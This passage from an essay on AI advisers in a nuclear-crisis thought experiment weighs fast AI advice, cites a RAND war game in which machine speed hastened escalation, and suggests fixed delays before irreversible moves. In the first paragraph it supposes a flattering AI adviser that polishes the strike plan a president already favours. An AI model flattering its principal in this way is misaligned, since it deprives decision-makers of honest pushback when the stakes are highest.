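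The same speed could have made a strike more likely. On the first day, the president leaned towards bombing, and an AI adviser that gave him a complete strike plan within the hour would have removed one practical reason for waiting. In an interview about the same thought experiment, *Will MacAskill on AI causing a "century in a decade"*, MacAskill contrasts a president surrounded by flatterers with one whose advisers are willing to push back, and expects AI advice to differ in the same way. A flattering adviser would have spent its 100 subjective days improving the plan the president already liked.

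A little evidence about machine speed in crises comes from a 2020 war game by the research organisation RAND, cited by Daniels, in which fast machine decisions led to quicker escalation and weakened deterrence. The machines also responded less well than people might have to signals that the other side wanted to de-escalate. This was one game, played with assumptions about machines that are now six years old, so it shows one way things could go wrong but not how likely that is.

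Fast advice is safest in such a crisis if the principal decides beforehand how long to wait before making any move that cannot be undone. A president could insist on a night's sleep before ordering a strike, unless an attack was already under way, and use the adviser to look for moves that leave time for this. Kennedy's blockade of Cuba was such a move, because he could lift or tighten it the next day. But waiting protects the president only if the other side also waits, and a government that fears a surprise attack may not believe that its opponent will.
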